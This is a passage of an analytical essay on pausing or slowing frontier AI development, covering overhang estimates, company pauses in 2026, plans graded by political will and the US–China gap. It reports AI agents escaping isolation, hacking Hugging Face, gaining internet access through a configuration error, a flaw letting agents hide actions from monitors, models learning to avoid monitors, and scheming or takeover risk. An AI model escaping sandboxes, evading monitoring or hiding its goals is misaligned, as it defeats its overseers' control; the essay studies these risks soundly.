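But a surgical pause needs somebody to recognise the right moment to stop. Alexander concedes that developers may not know how close they are to dangerous AI or how far ahead they are of their rivals. He reports that supporters would therefore be very cautious about both, which means stopping earlier and for less time than the ideal. Aguirre distrusts the whole approach and compares it to braking when the front wheels are already over a cliff.

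The argument for a late pause is also much stronger for some kinds of research than for others. An interpretability team gets more from six months with a nearly dangerous model than from six months with GPT-4. A mathematician working on a theory of agents may not need a model at all, so six months in 2023 would have been as useful as six months later.

A regulatory pause would last until a working regulator was in place. David Manheim proposed something like the US Food and Drug Administration, which would quickly approve small or familiar systems and examine new frontier models for dangerous abilities. Alexander expects regulators to err on the side of blocking too much. He cites nuclear power, where he says American regulators prevented major accidents by preventing new plants. The example is weaker than he suggests, because the Three Mile Island meltdown happened in 1979, four years after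 the regulator was established. Aguirre blames the accident largely on poor training and safety standards. A regulator would also fail if an AI system learned to behave well only during tests. Other participants wanted to tie a pause to particular dangerous capabilities instead of to a new agency.

Alexander was willing to consider a surgical or a regulatory pause, but would consider a strong one only if other countries joined. Manheim concluded that people had often argued against proposals nobody was making. Holly Elmore, who organises protests for a pause, told Alexander that most people asking for one want it to last a long time, until alignment research succeeds or effective regulation is in place. She said that if alignment turns out to be impossible, they want the pause to keep people alive.

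### Whether safety research needs stronger models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would make safety research worse. She reasons that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to watch how a model behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. During a pause they could do this only with models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well. She doesn't count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to say something harmful, as evidence of poor alignment, because clever people can manipulate a loyal human assistant too.

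Belrose's evidence comes from the period before GPT-3's release in 2020. Safety researchers then had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they worked on theory and toy problems. Belrose thinks this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led much of the theoretical work, has said its efforts failed. By contrast, training raw language models on people's ratings of their answers turned them into helpful assistants and also made them more capable. She therefore doubts that alignment research can do well while capabilities stand still.

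The comparison with the years before 2020 is weaker than it looks, because researchers then had no capable models, whereas a pause in 2023 would have left them with GPT-4. Karnofsky thought people could already learn a huge amount from the models available at the time. Alexander asked only a handful of alignment researchers, but they said they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. The failure of one theoretical programme also does not show that the methods that replaced it will work on superintelligence.

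Others rejected Belrose's claim that alignment was going well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes suggested that training a model to give nice answers might produce one that pleases the people in charge of it while secretly having other goals. Belrose replied that having a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations. She therefore thought that whether good behaviour carries over depends on how neural networks generalise, which researchers already know a fair amount about. The debate didn't settle the matter, but the OpenAI incident of 2026 is a reason to be less optimistic than she was, because good behaviour in ordinary use did not carry over to that test.

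Her argument is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. By 2026, AI agents could find training methods that reduced some alignment faults, as the previous section described, and GPT-4 could not have done that work. A ten-year pause starting in 2023 would have delayed that help by years. But a six-month pause would have ended in September 2023, and it is hard to believe that researchers would have run out of useful experiments on GPT-4 by then.

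### How overhang works

Belrose and Alexander also worried about overhang, the backlog of better chips and methods that speeds up progress after a pause. It grows each month of a pause, as the gap widens between the strongest model developers could train and the strongest they are allowed to train.

The computing power that a given sum buys would not grow much during a six-month pause. Belrose expects it to double every 2.5 years, as it did between 2006 and 2021, which means an increase of about 15% in six months and a factor of 16 in ten years. If better methods also halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, the same money would achieve about 1.9 times as much after a six-month pause.

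A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated that after a three-year pause companies could afford a training run effectively 32,000 times larger. He assumed that chips and methods would each improve 64-fold and that companies would spend eight times as much. The same calculation gives a factor of about 400 with Belrose's rate for chips and Carlsmith's for methods. That would still be a very large jump, but the gap between the two results shows how unreliable such estimates are.

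The time a pause buys depends on how much of the missed progress developers can recover. Stein-Perlman describes two extremes. Developers might return to where they would have been without the pause, or they might resume at the old rate from where they stopped. He thinks the outcome would fall between these but doesn't know where.

In a hypothetical example, developers pause for six months and then work at twice their normal speed until they have made up as much of the lost time as they can. The table shows how long this delays a dangerous system that would otherwise have been 4 or 24 months away.

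| Missed progress that developers can recover | Time bought, system four months away | Time bought, system 24 months away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Four months' worth | 4 months | 2 months |
| All six months' worth | 4 months | None |

In the middle row, developers work at double speed after the pause, so each month they recover one month of the delay. After four months they have used up the overhang, and they stay two months behind their original schedule. A system that was 24 months away when the pause began therefore arrives after 26 months. A system that was only four months away arrives after eight, because developers finish it two months after the pause ends, before they have used up the overhang.

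A late pause therefore produces a longer net delay, which is another argument for a surgical pause. The table doesn't show, however, that the last four months of progress take only two after the pause, so researchers get six more months with the present model but two fewer with the stronger models that follow. The pause does more harm than good if a month with those models is worth more than three with the present one, which seems unlikely when the present model is already close to dangerous. If the pause comes when the system is 24 months away, researchers lose four months with stronger models, and the threshold falls from three months to one and a half.

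### What would make the loss small

The surest way to preserve the time gained is to lift the pause gradually. In the example, a rule holding developers to their normal speed after the pause would preserve all six months. Belrose doubts that governments would manage this, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and politicians would be under pressure to end it quickly. Even a gradual end would let the chips available for training improve faster than they would have without a pause. Stein-Perlman advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a limit on training, and suggests a slowly rising limit or safety tests for each new model.

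Developers may also be unable to catch up quickly, because they learn from each training run how to do the next. A company that skipped a generation of models would probably get less out of a run ten times larger than a company that had trained that generation. It would also have missed the revenue and investment that new models bring in.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* goes further, arguing that a pause would reduce the overhang itself. AI companies would buy fewer chips, so chipmakers would invest less in better ones, and fewer people would enter the field. Commenters doubted this. One thought people would stay away only if they expected a pause to last for years. Another estimated that limiting only the largest training runs would leave about 90% of the problem, since nearly all other research would continue. The commenters are probably right about a six-month pause, because chipmakers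 are unlikely to change their plans for half a year. A short pause therefore creates a small overhang, but developers may still make up much of the short delay.

There are hardly any examples of overhang in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped progress, which then quickly returned to its old trend. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the war, while engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of very fast progress followed, though not quite enough to reach the old trend. AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more probably resume at its old pace or more slowly. This is reassuring about long pauses but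 much weaker evidence about six-month ones, because the one good case involved a 24-year gap and very few people were trying to build faster cars.

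## Company pauses lasting weeks in 2026

No company paused in 2023, but OpenAI and Anthropic each paused parts of their AI training in the second half of 2026, for periods ranging from 11 days to at least six weeks. OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety until then, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Neither company stopped altogether. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* describes both as halting the parts of their work they couldn't trust, until they had precautions in place. This is far less than campaigners for a pause want.

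In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks by trial and error and receives a reward for success. RL can teach a model to get the reward by cheating or doing harm. Both companies blamed part of what went wrong in 2026 on their RL environments, the simulated settings in which models practise.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length | End condition |
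|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on its newest models for release | Two weeks in summer | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Security tests and repairs |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks in summer, longer for some | New monitoring or a manual review |
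| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model | A date |

### OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped all work on its research computers in which a frontier model could run code or use tools with internet access, and decided case by case what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed the two-week RL pause and said the largest RL run was still on hold while the company trained and tested at a smaller scale to see how its models behaved. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

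OpenAI used the time mostly for security and monitoring. It isolated risky work from the internet and from other internal systems, and it extended monitoring to all RL training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also applied its alignment methods at more stages of training, for instance by improving the reward models that are supposed to penalise unsafe behaviour.

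About three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, and teams of AI agents spent part of the pause trying to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them escape isolation, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no easy way that agents could have reached the internet without its monitors detecting them.

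So 11 days was long enough to find and fix dangerous holes, including some that the summer pause had missed. It is less clear whether OpenAI fixed all of them. Two outside groups, Redwood Research and the AI evaluation non-profit METR, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

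### Anthropic

Anthropic's summer pause also followed unauthorised actions by its models, including some by Claude Mythos 5 during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company paused higher-risk RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks and built a classifier to monitor them. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid getting caught, and Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid creating that incentive. Most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

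The pretraining delay was different because no incident caused it. Dario Amodei announced it on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the sequel to his September essay calling for a slower pace. Anthropic would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, and he promised to extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" with progress by then (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*).

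Anthropic is using these weeks to improve the next model's alignment and to protect against theft of the company's model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and begun to replace outside software with its own. It was also improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data, and checking whether new training methods would make models harder to monitor. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and over 100 more were to follow.

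The last measure is a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, with an agency able to lengthen the period. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference between the two figures to competition and to investors who want new models quickly.

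### How much later dangerous AI would arrive

Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (1 December 2026) estimates the effects of these delays using a model built by the AI Futures Project. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

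By these estimates, only about 6% of the pretraining delay turns into extra time, mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Suppose a company needs both a new pretrained model and a better RL method before it can automate its research, and the method will not be ready until August. If pretraining then ends in April instead of February, the company loses no time. Even if everything has to wait for the pretrained model, researchers can spend the six weeks improving its training plan, and the later run will produce a stronger model than the earlier one would have.

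A waiting period is harder to get around, because it limits how much AI can help with research. A calculation much cruder than Lifland's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose the speed of research depends on the best model that researchers may use, and a rule makes them wait w days for each new one. A milestone then slips by about w × ln(R) days, where R is how many times faster research would have become by that point without the rule, and ln is the natural logarithm. If AI didn't speed up research at all, R would be 1 and there would be no delay. With a 14-day wait, the milestone would slip by about 14 days if research became 2.7 times faster, and by about 28 days if it became 7.4 times faster. The waits do not add up from model to model, because researchers are always 14 days behind the newest one.

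The one measurement available for this formula comes from METR, which spent nearly three months inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blog Tech Trenches reports that METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. If so, a 14-day wait throughout that year would have set Anthropic back about eight days. The wait would set the company back further in a year when AI sped up research more, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

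OpenAI's September pause probably delayed its research more, relative to the pause's length, than Anthropic's pretraining delay will. OpenAI stopped both training its strongest models and using them internally, so they couldn't help develop the next generation during the pause. OpenAI's permanent safeguards may delay its research more than either of its pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers. If computing power were the only limit, research under monitoring would run at five-sixths of its former speed and fall two months behind in a year. The actual slowdown is probably much smaller, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything and can buy more chips, but it continues after the pause ends.

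Lifland says his figures for the legal wait are highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might avoid some of the wait by improving their models in small steps. For the pretraining delay, Lifland thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. Nobody has yet been able to check such a model against a real automation of AI research, and Lifland favours a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so low estimates for Amodei's measures suit his argument. But even if the pretraining figure were ten times too low, the six weeks would gain less than a month.

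These figures also leave out rivals, which could overtake a company that waits alone.

### Whether six weeks is a lot

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it by falling six weeks behind schedule. Amodei also estimates that the American lead over major Chinese developers is at most six to twelve months in most cases.

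He and Lifland are measuring different things, so they could both be right. A company that releases its next model six weeks late may lose customers and still reach dangerous capabilities almost on schedule. But the less the pause delays those capabilities, the less Anthropic must fall behind technically. If its researchers can make up nearly all of the six weeks, they can also make up most of the ground lost to competitors, and the lasting harm to the company is mainly commercial.

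Even the commercial cost is hard to see so far. Anthropic still released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, although it has suspended the general release of some newer models. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to his essay, because index funds had to buy the newly listed stock that day.

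In an essay of 30 November, summarised in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It adds that it often has to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

### Who can check

The blog Tech Trenches argues that outsiders can't confirm Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since the company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But that disclosure doesn't show how long the delay was or whether the original schedule was realistic.

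The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which work counts as safety research, and the line between safety research and other work is often blurred. A better method for finding errors in a model's code, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay contains no commitment to record which projects used a new model during the 14 days, or to publish that record.

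Evaluators inside the companies could do some of this checking. Anthropic has agreed to outside evaluation by METR and has begun working with evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. They could compare training schedules with computer logs and check which teams used a new model. The public would still have to trust their summary, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its report on the company's speed.

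The companies also decide when their own pauses end. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should mean taking however long it takes to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view and notes that nothing guarantees the companies will give themselves enough time. OpenAI's experience supports this concern. It restarted its largest run under its own new requirements in August and had another escape in September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of improvised decisions, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also wants tools for coordinating the pace between companies and countries.

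### What slow research could gain

Most of the work described above takes days or months. The companies repaired software, installed monitors, cleaned up training environments and tested how their newest models behaved. None of the published accounts mentions a pause that advanced a long-term research agenda.

In the earlier worked example, where powerful AI is three years away, the extra time alone could do little. This table uses Lifland's medians as the time bought and gives the rise in each agenda's chance of finishing before powerful AI arrives.

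| Measure | Time bought | Two-year agenda | Ten-year agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | 2 weeks | 0.6 points | 0.2 points |
| Legal wait of 60–90 days | 2 months | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |

Even the legal wait gives the ten-year agenda less than one percentage point. The two-year agenda gains more from each of the three measures, as it did from every short pause in that example.

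Long-horizon research could gain more from transferred staff than from the delay itself. A hundred people do about 11 person-years of work in six weeks, but 200 person-years if they stay for two years. The added labor would help work that can be done in parallel much more than work that must be done in sequence. So far, the transfers have gone mainly to urgent engineering, which can displace research. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that an earlier security effort, which began in April and included about 150 product engineers, took priority over "other work (including research) where necessary". Anthropic did not say which research was displaced.

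A pause can also interrupt safety research. In August, many of OpenAI's projects that used Astra, its newest model, were waiting to move to more secure computers, and the company moved safety and alignment work first. Interpretability researchers who need such a model lose time while they wait. Theorists who don't need it can keep working, but they gain only the few days or weeks by which the pause delays dangerous AI.

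Whether weeks are enough depends on how hard alignment is. Amodei thinks companies can make the risks very small with the right choices, and that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable. If he is right, a few weeks of careful work before each new model might be most of what is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement.

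## Slowdowns of a few months to three years

A slowdown of several months to about three years is longer than anything AI companies have tried and much shorter than Lifland thinks alignment needs. Unlike a ten-year slowdown, it might not require an agreement between rivals, because a company or country that is far enough ahead can slow down by itself. It could also last long enough for some experimental research to turn an idea into a working method.

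### Plans graded by political will

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts possible responses to misaligned AI by the political will they need. With less political will, there is less time for safety work.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, in close international cooperation | About ten years | Extensive safety research and a slow, controlled rise in AI capabilities |
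| B | The US government | One to three years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | Getting what research it can out of AI, and preparing a handoff that is plausibly safe |
| E | Hardly anyone | None | Building political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Dividing the difference by ten years gives 6.8 percentage points for each additional year, but that overstates the effect of time alone. Hardly anyone under Plan E is trying to make AI safe, so a company that made a serious effort would lower the risk even without slowing down.

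The benefit of the first year of slowdown depends on how much of the fall in risk from 75% to 7% is due to extra time. Suppose each year removes the same share of the remaining risk. If the whole fall is due to ten extra years, the first year cuts the risk by about 16 percentage points and the tenth by about 2. But if a serious effort with no extra time would bring the risk down to 30%, only the fall from 30% to 7% is due to the ten years, and the first year cuts the risk by about 4 points. The first year helps most in both cases, but people might accept a much larger sacrifice for 16 points than for 4.

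Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to make Plans C and D go better, and he stresses the role of staff and leaders at AI companies. This advice makes most sense if effort matters a great deal compared with time, since a company can make an effort without much political support.

Even the few months in Plan C may be more than a company would give up. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked an audience of about a hundred people how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would sacrifice for safety. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), the typical guess was a lead of three months, of which the company would give up a third. That one month is half the minimum in Plan C. A show of hands is weak evidence, but about 40% of the audience worked at frontier AI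 companies.

### When to spend a short lead

A company that can slow down for only a few months has to decide when to do so. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen discuss this in an alignment roadmap that accompanies AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world puts off superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, is for a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its rivals.

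They divide the period into four phases. In the first, the company prepares, until AI speeds up the labour that goes into AI research about threefold. Up to then, AI neither poses a major existential risk nor makes much difference to safety research. In the second phase, AI can do a lot of safety work but may also be capable of secretly working against its developers, so the company has to guard against that while it keeps building stronger models. The third phase is the pause, which uses up most of the lead and ends with the handoff. In the fourth phase, AI systems manage what follows, including training their successors.

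The pause starts when a model is just capable enough to take over safety research. The company doesn't need to trust the model yet, because it spends the pause trying to make the model trustworthy and better at safety research without making it more capable in general. Greenblatt and Larsen would keep some of the lead for after the handoff, when the AI systems will need time to make their own successors safe while rivals catch up.

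A more capable AI gets more safety research done in a month, and people can learn more from studying a system that is close to the dangerous ones. Both are reasons for a company to save its lead until this point, provided it can get there without too much risk. Waiting even longer would be more dangerous, and Greenblatt and Larsen expect it would produce hardly any more research, because people could not check a smarter AI's work any faster.

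The following example uses invented numbers. A company has a nine-month lead and wants to keep one month in reserve. AI would make its safety research three times as fast if it paused now, and ten times as fast if it waited until the roadmap's pause point. An eight-month pause now would produce 24 months' worth of research, and the same pause later would produce 80. The company should wait, unless continuing AI development until then would be too dangerous.

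Pausing now can be better than waiting if rivals advance mainly by copying or stealing the company's work, because they slow down when the company pauses, as in Gan's model. If each month of pausing shortens the company's lead by only a quarter of a month, the company can pause now for 32 months and get 96 months' worth of research, more than it would get by waiting. In this example, pausing now is better whenever each month of pausing shortens the lead by less than 0.3 months.

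Greenblatt and Larsen make an exception when a company has poor security and China's progress depends mostly on leaked models and methods. They think an early slowdown then has almost no downside, and that American companies should perhaps go only as fast as China would have gone anyway. They would also pause earlier if the company's lead was long enough for two pauses. Trouble controlling the models before the usual pause point might be another reason to pause early, but they think overall risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some of that danger and saves the time for making the handoff safe.

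They would pause later if people had reliable ways to control and check smarter AI, because the company could then get more research out of it. Having a method that would clearly keep stronger models honest is another reason to continue development. A safety team that cannot persuade its company to stop may have to wait for better AI and do what it can.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow the roadmap. They think a company would more likely build well past the pause point and gradually let control pass to its AI systems as people became too slow to keep up. Even if a company followed the roadmap, they think a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome, because a few months is too short to make the handoff safe with any confidence.

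The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also favours saving time for the later stages. If a government permanently limits the share of computing power that companies may use for research, most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly, with outside assessors estimating the risk each company poses, so that companies slow down most when their AI is most dangerous.

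In its example, AI would take 18 months at full speed to get from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every cognitive task, with a 75% risk of takeover. The limit might reduce the risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, this allows each a risk of about 1% a month.

A monthly risk limit of 1% per company fits a slowdown of about 18 months. If three companies each ran that risk every month for three years, the total would be about 66%, so a slowdown that long would need a limit of roughly half a percent. A longer slowdown reduces the total risk only if companies use the time to lower their monthly risk.

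### A project that needs three to five years

Copying a human brain into a computer (whole brain emulation) would probably take longer than a slowdown of this length. Greenblatt and Larsen include it as an alternative to the handoff. Emulated people could work as fast as AI systems, so nobody would have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check.

With very low confidence, they estimate that emulation would take three to five years once fairly powerful AI exists. That assumes an enormous effort, which might cost trillions of dollars and use the government's emergency powers over industry. They think it would be very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

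The arithmetic supports them, since Plan C's longest lead in the roadmap, 12 months, is a third of their shortest estimate. If the median time is four years and the uncertainty is the same as in the earlier worked example, the chance of finishing is about 4% after one year and 36% after three. Those figures assume that the whole effort starts on the first day, fully funded. The emulated researchers would also need time afterwards to work on alignment.

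The memo on brain emulation mentioned at the beginning gave a shorter time of six months to somewhat over a year, but for work done with very advanced AI. A company could therefore speed up emulation by building stronger AI first, which is what the slowdown is supposed to postpone. Greenblatt and Larsen partly accept this. They say a company that has given up on a handoff may continue up to the strongest AI that people can still control. Preferably, the company would get its AI systems to stop scheming against people before putting them to work on emulation, which adds a step before the project can go at full speed.

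Unfinished brain emulation work would do little to make AI safe, since researchers cannot use a scan of a mouse brain, for example, to check an AI's reasoning. The main reason to start such a project in a three-year slowdown is that the unfinished work would be useful if the slowdown were later extended.

### Amodei's extra year or two

The case for a slowdown of about this length is strongest for research on existing models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk of a serious failure could fall greatly if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and companies used that time to advance alignment. The year or two is the time gained, so the slowdown itself might have to last longer.

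Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them to researching human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models are a nearly endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment and interpretability, and test models more thoroughly. All of this work plausibly takes weeks to years, so it suits the time he asks for. He doesn't list theoretical work, which depends much less on current models.

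He also thinks there is little time left. He believes AI progress has become drastically faster since the summer of 2026 because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. He worries that in six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If researchers have only six to 12 months before AI gets that dangerous, one extra year would double or triple their time, whereas it would add only a third if they had three years. If each doubling of the work brings roughly the same benefit, as Cotton-Barratt expects, the extra year is worth about two and a half to four times as much with six to 12 months left as with three years left.

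Lifland agrees that time is valuable but doesn't believe people are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Part of the disagreement is over how much risk is acceptable. An extra year or two could cut the risk in half and still leave it far above what Lifland would accept.

The measures Amodei supports would also delay AI by less than a year, at least at first. The legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would add two to five months by Lifland's estimates, depending on the milestone. The AI Futures Project suggests a nine-month waiting period instead. If the delay grows in proportion to the waiting period, this would delay the automation of AI research by around seven months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 13 to 18 months. So a delay of a year or two is possible, but the waiting period would have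 to be three or four times as long as the one Amodei wants to start with.

Much of that extra time would come late, which is also when Greenblatt and Larsen think a company should spend its lead.

### How a rival's distance limits a slowdown

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei grants that the United States' lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down by themselves. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued against slowing down, saying that the country was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts".

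The limit is easy to calculate if both countries would otherwise advance at the same speed and China keeps its normal pace. If the United States slows to a share r of its normal pace, it falls a further 1 − r months behind its old schedule every month, so a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − r) months. The next table shows the results for leads of 6.5 and 13 months.

| Pace of American progress | Time until China catches up, 6.5-month lead | Time until China catches up, 13-month lead |
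|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 months | 13 months |
| Half the normal pace | 13 months | 26 months |
| Three-quarters of the normal pace | 26 months | 52 months |

The slowdown buys 6.5 months in every row of the middle column and 13 months in every row of the last. After that, China reaches each new level of capability first, on its own schedule. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but does not raise the maximum time it can buy. American companies can choose when to use that time, either by working at full speed now and halting later or by spreading the same delay over two years.

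Greenblatt and Larsen also mention that a company could pause for good, let its rivals overtake it, put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever builds the most advanced AI. The pause would still delay the most advanced AI by no more than the company's lead, but the safety research could continue after that lead ran out. They doubt that any chief executive would agree. The new leader might also not use the research well, though they add that this argument is convenient for a company that wants to stay ahead.

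### How far behind China really is

The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated in December 2026 that Chinese AI was six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the current gap at about six and a half months. Both estimates mostly compare models' public release dates. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk estimates that the real gap is about two months longer.

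The larger estimate starts from computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power, that should put the American companies about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that Chinese companies make up half of this lead through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Because they are behind, Chinese companies can also buy older training data and practice environments cheaply, read about methods that Americans have already proved, and sometimes steal secrets.

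*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that people considering a slowdown need to know what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. If American companies stopped completely, Chinese companies could copy their way up to the last American models in about six and a half months. They would then have nobody to copy, and the institute estimates that their own computing power would not take them any further until about month 13. The halt could therefore buy up to twice as much time as the present gap suggests, though probably somewhat less, because Chinese researchers could use the copied models to help develop better ones.

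The 13-month estimate depends on whose computing power is compared. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one between the two countries, and at about 3.5 to one between a leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. At the institute's conversion rate, nine to one corresponds to a lead of about ten months, and 3.5 to one to about six months, which is close to the existing gap. If six months is right, copying explains very little of China's progress, and a slowdown in the United States would hardly slow China.

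### Why slowing down might cost less lead

ChinaTalk argues that a company that gives up a large share of its computing power falls behind by relatively little, because each step up in capability needs several times as much computing power as the last. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, each halving sets a company back about three and a quarter months. An American company that used only half its computing power for research would fall about that far behind its old schedule, and one that used a quarter would fall six and a half months behind. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would take away a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

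This calculation assumes the loss happens only once, which is plausible while people do most of the research. When AI systems do most of it, a company's computing power also determines how many researchers it has, and a company with half as many may fall further behind every month.

The second argument is about holding finished models back from the public for longer, for instance to test them. If American companies waited six more months before each release, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' less progress to copy, so the gap between the best American and Chinese models might stay the same or even grow. The delay would not itself slow AI development, because companies would keep developing stronger models internally. But it could lengthen the American lead, and a longer lead would let American companies slow down for longer later.

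Parrack gives another reason to think that pacing is feasible. He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could therefore match the Chinese company's speed while using less than a third of its computing power for research. A year's work would then take 23 months, giving the company 11 more months for safety without reducing its lead. If this held every year, the time gained would have no fixed limit.

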